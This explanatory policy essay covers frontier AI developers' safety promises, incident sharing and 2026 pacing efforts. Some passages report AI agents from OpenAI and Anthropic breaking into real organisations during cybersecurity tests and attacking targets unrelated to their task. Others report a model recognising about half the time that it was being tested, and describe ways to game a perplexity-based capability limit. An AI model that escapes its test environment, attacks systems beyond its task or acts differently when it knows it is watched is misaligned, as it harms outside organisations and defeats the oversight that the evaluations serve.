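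From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

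Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company searched its own records in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations during tests. Its staff had believed that the test machines had no internet access.

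A public announcement prompted Anthropic to search for the problem, which it found about a day after starting. The announcement came eight weeks after a team at OpenAI had first seen models reach the internet. A private warning in late May could not have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents. The earliest of the three found in the first search dated from April, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth from January, which that search had missed. But a warning might have exposed these incidents sooner and prevented any that came after it.

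The simpler reading is that Anthropic learned of the problem when everybody else did, though OpenAI may have sent its rivals a confidential notice that Anthropic did not act on. Agents that get onto the internet on their own would seem to count as a capability of concern under the forum's agreement, which both companies had signed. Yet Avcioglu's timeline mentions only Hugging Face and the public. Anthropic says it notified its testing partner, the three organisations and the operators of a software registry misused by one model, but its account mentions no other developer.

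Anthropic publicly urged other labs to carry out similar reviews, and Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models. Public disclosure therefore spread the lesson, though with a drawback that a private warning would have avoided. It also invited comparisons, and a company that expects its rivals to make them has a reason to disclose less. Anthropic, for example, commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed four ways its own incidents differed, including that OpenAI's models had exploited a new vulnerability while Claude had used a connection left open by mistake.

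Several groups concluded that developers needed a better way to share reports of AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reported that on 4 August an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations proposed an exchange for confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation said that no broadly adopted framework for this existed. The FMF's agreement was 16 months old by then, but it covered only six companies. In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small international pilot for incident reporting so that lessons would not stay within one company or country, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

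*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the research institute GovAI, proposes relying less on goodwill. OpenAI notified the European Union about the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules do not require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI wants governments to require reports of near misses and make sure other developers hear the lessons. It also proposes testing some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

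This conflicts with the forum's preference for handling near misses voluntarily. The forum worries that broad legal duties would discourage companies from sharing early warnings with each other. That would be a serious loss if companies were sharing many warnings, but the events of May to July suggest they were not. A legal duty could also discourage companies from staying silent about failures that others can't detect, because a company that hid a failure would risk a penalty if a leak or an investigation later exposed it.

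### Warnings about a developer's own progress

A developer whose unreleased model has become dangerously good at hacking or biology could help its rivals by telling them. The rivals would know what to test for, and might strengthen their safeguards before their own models reached the same level. But the race models discussed earlier imply that rivals might hurry if they learned they were close behind.

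The forum's agreement allows such warnings, and the February update implies that members have sent some, but none of the examples it gives is a warning. Companies do publish test results for dangerous abilities, but usually when they announce a model, when the results also advertise how capable it is. An earlier private warning would be better evidence of trust, especially if it included enough detail for rivals to repeat the test.

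## Whether AI developers kept their promises of 2023 to 2025

Outsiders can check what AI developers promised in public, though they cannot count the warnings developers send each other in private. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on new models, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. None of the eight commitments explicitly requires a company to delay or withhold a model.

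### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

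| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% |
| Research harms to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Guard model weights | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives 17% for guarding model weights, but that figure counts Palantir as scoring zero. The published results use 22.9%, which counts Palantir as scoring full marks and is consistent with the overall average of 53%.

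The top score is inflated, because companies that made no sound or image generators automatically got full marks for labelling. A point also doesn't mean that a measure works. Meta earned full marks for labelling, but Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, could detect its audio watermark in only one of ten clips after changing the speed or adding noise. Meta's image and video watermarks survived in 19 of 20 altered samples.

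Some of the low scores are also misleading. A company may have excellent security and sensibly refuse to describe it, and only the commitment on reports required companies to publish anything. Still, the scores roughly fit the companies' incentives. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they gave the US government non-public information.

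### Why the forum's members scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. This is the most favourable statistic about the forum in the published research, but it doesn't show that the forum caused the difference.

The two groups are different kinds of company. Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir were not competing to build the most capable general-purpose models, so they had less reason to publish tests for biological weapons or self-replication. Most Forum members are also very large firms that employ staff to write such documents. The Forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines, which creates the same selection effect that made the chemical industry's Responsible Care program hard to judge.

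All six members were among the first seven companies to sign. That first group averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the companies that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 37%. Its low score may not be due to its absence from the forum, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 and it stopped competing at the frontier.

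A small part of the gap comes from the scoring itself. One indicator gives a point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and another gives a point for sharing information with other companies. All six members earned both points. Without these two indicators, members would average about 73% and the others 42%, so the gap would shrink from 34 percentage points to about 30.

Amazon and Meta offer a better test, because they joined the forum only in May 2024. If their scores rose more between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024 than those of similar companies outside the forum, that would be decent evidence that the forum had an effect. But Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, giving Amazon and Meta 67% each and the four founders an average of 78%. Longer membership might explain the difference, but so might whatever led the founders to set up the forum.

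### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments something closer to restraint. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

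The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "if-then commitments" for companies' promises to take specified safety measures if their models reach certain thresholds. Keeping these promises could require a costly delay. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model has reached them. The 2024 Seoul commitments also let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons.

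Four more companies later signed, bringing the total to 20. In early 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed eleven published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. All six forum members had published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done so before the Seoul summit, so the promise to publish required little or nothing new from them. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published in the first ten days of February 2025, which is good evidence that a public deadline can make companies produce a document on time.

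Not every company kept its promise. Nvidia published its framework by March, but xAI, which had promised to revise its draft within three months, replaced it only in August. As of November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had still published no framework, including all three Chinese ones, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR also listed Mistral and Inflection among the companies that had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

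Publishing a framework did not always fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, judged that ten of the original sixteen signatories had failed to deliver everything they had promised. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had both published something. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to compare twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

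These scores allow a somewhat fairer comparison of forum members with other companies, because every company in the study had published a framework. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the six forum members average 26% and the six others 19%. Two members, Google DeepMind and Meta, score below the median, while G42, a non-member from the United Arab Emirates, comes second. Six companies in each group are too few for a firm conclusion, but the members' advantage looks much smaller here than in the White House scores.

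All these studies assess published documents, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less in practice than it promises. There is some evidence that companies acted on their frameworks when models approached the thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July. Such safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users. However, neither company had to withhold its model. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the range of insider threats that its security standard had to cover.

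### How the frameworks changed

A company can rewrite an inconvenient promise instead of breaking it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and tracked each commitment. Of 306 commitments that changed materially, 230, or 75%, became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document or a non-binding section. If the 173 new commitments were also included and all counted as strengthenings, those 230 would make up about 48% of all changes.

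When forum members changed an existing commitment, they weakened it about 78% of the time, compared with 67% for xAI and Naver, the two companies outside the forum. Members also added far more new commitments. Two outside companies are too few to show that membership made anything worse, but the comparison gives no sign that the forum kept its members from weakening their promises.

Readers often could not learn about these changes from the companies' own announcements. Zhu found that where a company published an account of its revision, 64% of material changes were missing or described only vaguely, and about 30% were missing completely. Among changes that weakened commitments, 70% were missing or vague, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. Zhu does not infer that the companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write such accounts may be proudest of what they added.

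Claude models did much of the coding behind these counts, and no other person independently checked the author's decisions. The counts also give a minor change in wording the same weight as the loss of a promise to stop development. The direction they show is probably right, since other AI models that recoded a sample found a similar share of weakenings, but the most important revisions need closer examination.

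### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI replaced its first framework in April 2025. Zhu traced 41 commitments in the old version and found that 30 had become weaker, moved or disappeared. Two had become stronger, and ten were new. For example, the old framework committed OpenAI to keep enabling outside research and government access, but the new one replaced that with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

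The most important addition for competition allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards reduce the total danger less once such a model is available.

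If OpenAI's rules required five layers of protection against biological misuse and a rival released an equally capable model with two, OpenAI could drop to three, if it judged that the other conditions were met. If every careful developer had a similar clause, one careless company could lead them all to drop to three, even if it had never joined a forum. If each of eight developers had a 10% chance of releasing such a model in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 57%.

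According to Stelling and colleagues, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework also allows the company to consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The previous version had no such provision. Meta's framework applied its threshold only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival's model had the same ability.

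These clauses are defensible. A developer that keeps expensive safeguards while everybody else drops them may lose customers without making the world much safer. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. A conditional promise may also be more believable than a promise to wait whatever happens, because in a stag hunt no developer wants to wait alone.

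However, the clauses probably do little to deter carelessness. A company that releases a dangerous model loses little when OpenAI relaxes its own safeguards, and the public bears most of the harm.

Anthropic's policy already had a similar clause, and in February 2026 the company went further by dropping its promise to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. Zhu found that this revision, version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, weakened, moved or removed 56 existing commitments, strengthened four and added 26. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and introduced regular public reports on risk.

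Anthropic explained that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also thought that one company could not achieve some of the strongest protections by itself, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped when it wrote the first policy in 2023.

Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's public explanation of its revision with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. But according to Zhu's analysis, this long explanation omitted 27 of the revision's 86 material changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

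The revision is strong evidence about unilateral promises. Anthropic had made one of the industry's clearest commitments to stop, and withdrew it as its models grew more capable and stopping became a more realistic prospect. Downs and colleagues would expect a deep promise without penalties to end this way. The revision is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if its rivals also agreed to stop, because its stated objection was to stopping alone.

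By then Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had belonged to the same forum for more than two years, but regular contact had not made them confident enough to commit to safeguards regardless of what competitors did. They may have trusted each other and worried mainly about xAI and the Chinese developers. If so, more meetings among the six members would not have solved the problem.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

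In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a report, including the safety tests it had carried out, on every significant new public release. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a major model. It published a short model card (a summary of the model's abilities and tests) on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April.

Google said the March version was experimental and that it would publish documentation when it made the model generally available. It also said it had tested the model for safety before release. Critics replied that the public was already using the model. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security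 Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

Whether Google broke its promise depends partly on whether an experimental version counts as a release. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text set a deadline for reporting on a new model. Chayes and Chayes blamed this kind of ambiguity for many apparent breaches of treaties. But Google knew how the public would use the model, and it could have avoided the dispute by holding the model back for three weeks or finishing the report sooner. It chose to release the model first, which suggests that it cared more about being on the market than about reporting on time.

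### When promises became law

Several of these promises are now legal duties, at least for the largest developers. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day they deploy it, which removes most of the ambiguity in the Gemini case. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which they give regulators their framework and any update to it.

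| Promise | Legal duty since then |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Yes, in California; under the EU code, companies give it to regulators |
| Publish a report on each major new model (White House) | Yes, in California |
| Label AI-generated sound and images (White House) | Yes, in the EU |
| Withhold a model if its risks stay too high (Seoul) | In California, only as far as the company's own framework promises it |
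| Share warnings with rivals (White House) | No |

A framework that a company published in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of goodwill. The rush of frameworks in February 2025 was not purely voluntary either, because the EU had already passed its AI Act and companies knew that its rules for general-purpose models would apply that August. The early frameworks of 2023 are better evidence, because no law required them or was about to.

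The laws let companies largely decide how much to promise. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it may weaken its commitments. Zhu compared three revisions published before the law took effect with five published after. In their own accounts of the revisions, companies omitted or only vaguely described 60% of the changes before the law and 67% after. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but disclosure did not improve among them. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

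SB 53 also gives the promises some enforcement. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If releasing a model eight weeks early were worth $300 million, a single fine would be at most about 0.3% of the gain. The developer would also face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, which might worry it more. But a company that fears even a small fine can promise less, and the law then holds it only to the weaker promise.

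## The attempts of 2026 to slow down together

Until 2026, each company decided for itself when a model was too dangerous to build or release. That year, employees and executives of rival companies began to argue publicly that the whole industry should slow down. Several companies let outsiders see more of their work, and Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed some training. But no company appears to have delayed anything because a rival agreed to do the same.

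### The employees' statement and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition mentioned at the start, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. They included the top scientists at three rivals: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao of Meta. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

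The signatories gave up very little. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now. Even a company that intended to keep racing could endorse that. But the statement may have reduced the kind of doubt that prevents cooperation in a stag hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. People at each company could now see that many of their counterparts elsewhere were worried too, and those counterparts could see the same about them.

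On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

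Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei put the evaluators first because they would let others verify a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed only to this first step, but its commitment did not depend on what its rivals decided.

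The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI business endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. This matched the one step Anthropic had taken. None of the three announced a limit on how fast their own company would advance.

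### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company would monitor what its models could do and make sure they did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and then an outside auditor or evaluator would do the same. An independent committee of the company's board would receive both sets of findings and make sure that any problems were fixed.

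The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which makes the accord a second voluntary forum alongside the Frontier Model Forum, with different members. xAI and Nvidia signed, although neither belongs to the older forum. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony, but neither company signed, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. xAI's signature matters because the other developers had good reason to fear that it would keep going while they waited.

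The signatories did not promise to wait for anything. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the president's terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism. The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could comply using tests of very different difficulty.

It had no dates either until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed:

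| Layer | Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a plan and timetable | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Outsiders will easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor has found anything. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. On the boards, CNA quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to have the committees meet. A company could meet every deadline and still train and release models as fast as before.

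### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators about a month after Amodei made it. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can object publicly to those redactions without revealing what they cover.

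METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

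OpenAI followed in mid-November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Reuters had reported in October that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both still choose their own evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that both are doing something useful but that neither has given evaluators the full access an employee has.

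Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia do not appear to have announced anything similar by early December. They had promised to hire auditors by the end of the month, but an auditor who occasionally checks a company's controls may see much less than someone who works there every day.

METR has a presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if the two companies agreed on a limit, it could tell each one whether the other was keeping to it without revealing how capable the other's models were. For now, the companies have no joint limit.

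An earlier METR investigation had estimated in early November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Amodei had called for a slowdown while METR was gathering its evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as accepting that the company's many redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they would also justify redacting almost any evidence about why a company is ahead.

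### What Anthropic and OpenAI delayed

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve its security and its models' alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

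Anthropic also said it would not use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. The rule is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Amodei called it an experiment and wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60–90 days. The company also held back general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse.

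Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues against taking the delay at face value. No outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers had not had to wait for those. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a share prospectus filed on 26 October. The essay's critic concedes that this makes the delay more likely to be real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

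How much Anthropic gave up is harder to judge. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Yet Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Some of that rise probably came from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes. Investors at least did not treat the delay as a disaster, and if customers and recruits also approve, Anthropic may have given up less than Amodei suggests.

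The public may have gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, advocates a temporary pause agreed between the United States and China, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. A joint pause could achieve much more than one company's delay.

Suppose Anthropic would reach a dangerous capability on day 100 and OpenAI on day 110. If only Anthropic waits 42 days, the capability arrives on day 110, and the public gains ten days. If both companies wait 42 days, it arrives on day 142. If OpenAI were ahead instead, Anthropic waiting alone would gain the public nothing. A company that waits alone bears the full burden of waiting, while its rivals' progress cancels most of the benefit.

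Anthropic's rivals were still releasing models. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* covers OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon, all new in November. Anthropic's announcement therefore did not lead to a general pause in releases. These releases are weak evidence about whether OpenAI or Google had slowed their training, because both companies must have trained the models earlier.

Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed down in 2026. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more tests. The testers then told OpenAI that they could not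 tell whether Astra was safe, partly because the model recognised about half the time that it was in a test. OpenAI probably gave something up by pausing, but it released Astra without waiting for better tests.

### A speed limit measured by perplexity

Companies that want to slow down together have to agree on what they are limiting. In November, Pachocki proposed a measure called perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get". Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

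A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that for three tokens in a row, it gave the correct token probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. Taking the natural logarithm of each probability, averaging them and dropping the minus sign gives 0.80. This number is called the log-perplexity, or loss, and it is lower for better models.

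On OpenAI's internal test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers might promise not to go below 0.70 until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

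Pachocki acknowledged that publishing these figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that he was "responding in kind". Rivals have least reason to share news of their own progress, so this exchange is more impressive than a joint warning about Chinese copying. However, both companies disclosed only what they had already built, and neither agreed to a limit.

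Kaplan supported the idea of shared measures but thought that loss alone would make a poor limit. It measures only pretraining. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and completing tasks, which can make it far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese report on the reply, gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores that Anthropic calculated:

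| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, and it was one reason he wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements.

Developers could also cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's point that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost. For example, it could change how the model divides text into tokens. If each token covers 10% more text, the same model makes fewer predictions per passage, and its loss per token rises by 10%. A model with a loss of 0.68, below a required minimum of 0.70, would then score about 0.75 and appear to comply. Measuring loss per character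 would prevent this trick, but a determined company would look for others.

Such tricks matter because they delay detection. In the repeated game described earlier, a developer that can hide a breach for eight rounds will keep its promise only if its discount factor is at least about 0.92, instead of 0.5. If nobody can ever detect a breach, the developers again face a prisoner's dilemma in which promises don't change the incentives, and only the honest developers slow down.

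A limit that is hard to evade may also shift competition to activities it does not cover. Kaplan warned that limiting only pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic has found evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. The 2014 naval code may have had a similar effect by encouraging China to rely on its coast guard, which the code did not cover.

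In addition to loss, Kaplan would therefore track what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also use embedded evaluators and a waiting period before companies use a new model to develop its successor. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these at once. But more measures give companies more to argue about, and tests of finished models become less reliable when the models can detect that they are being tested. Each company may also prefer the measure that would constrain its rivals sooner.

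The New Indian Express compares the problem with arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. A limit on AI therefore depends more on access for evaluators than the ban on atmospheric tests did.

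Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Altman suggested discussing perplexity could help the companies keep their promise under the White House Accord to develop standards. The commitments of 3 December include no question about restraint, so this discussion would give the companies one to settle at the accord's regular meetings.

### Pressure from Washington, Beijing and investors

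On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" describes both cases.

The episode showed that the government could act quickly against a frontier developer. But the threat of regulation supports a forum only if companies know what conduct would lead to regulation. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the main companies on 4 August to clear up confusion about how it regulated frontier models. The rules stayed private, which annoyed smaller developers. Companies that cannot see the rules have no way to know whether waiting eight weeks would protect them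 from government action like that in June.

President Donald Trump also opposed a slowdown. Within 72 hours of Amodei's September essay, he called fear of AI a "hoax", and he said "whoever wins AI, wins". If the winner gets the whole prize, a developer has more reason to release early, as in the earlier example with an extra 100 points for the last round. The threat of government action may therefore have encouraged companies to adopt better controls, but it gave them no reason to slow down.

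China's official response was hostile. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to protect American dominance with technological barriers. The charge had some basis, because Amodei also wanted to keep strict controls on exports to China. The New Indian Express cites a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leading country pauses while the one behind races to catch up. The trailing country slows down when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting off its chips does not have the same effect.

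The two governments did agree on a narrower measure. In September, when it hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised those steps in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. Like the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, it would help both sides avoid an accident that neither wants, but it would not require either to train its models more slowly.

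Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares, and on 19 November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Its executives now have shareholders who may object to a long delay, although a reputation for caution may also have helped the sale. Anthropic had both incentives when it announced its six-week delay, so the announcement is weaker evidence of its motives than a similar one from a private company with no shares to sell.

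### Which steps depended on rivals

The steps companies had taken by early December divide fairly clearly into those a company took on its own and those that followed a rival's step.

| Step | What the company gave up | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February–June | Part of its lead | No |
| OpenAI pauses its biggest training run | A few weeks | No |
| Anthropic admits METR, October | Some secrecy | No |
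| OpenAI admits evaluators, November | Some secrecy | It followed Anthropic |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks | No |
| OpenAI publishes its perplexity figures, November | Some secrecy | No |
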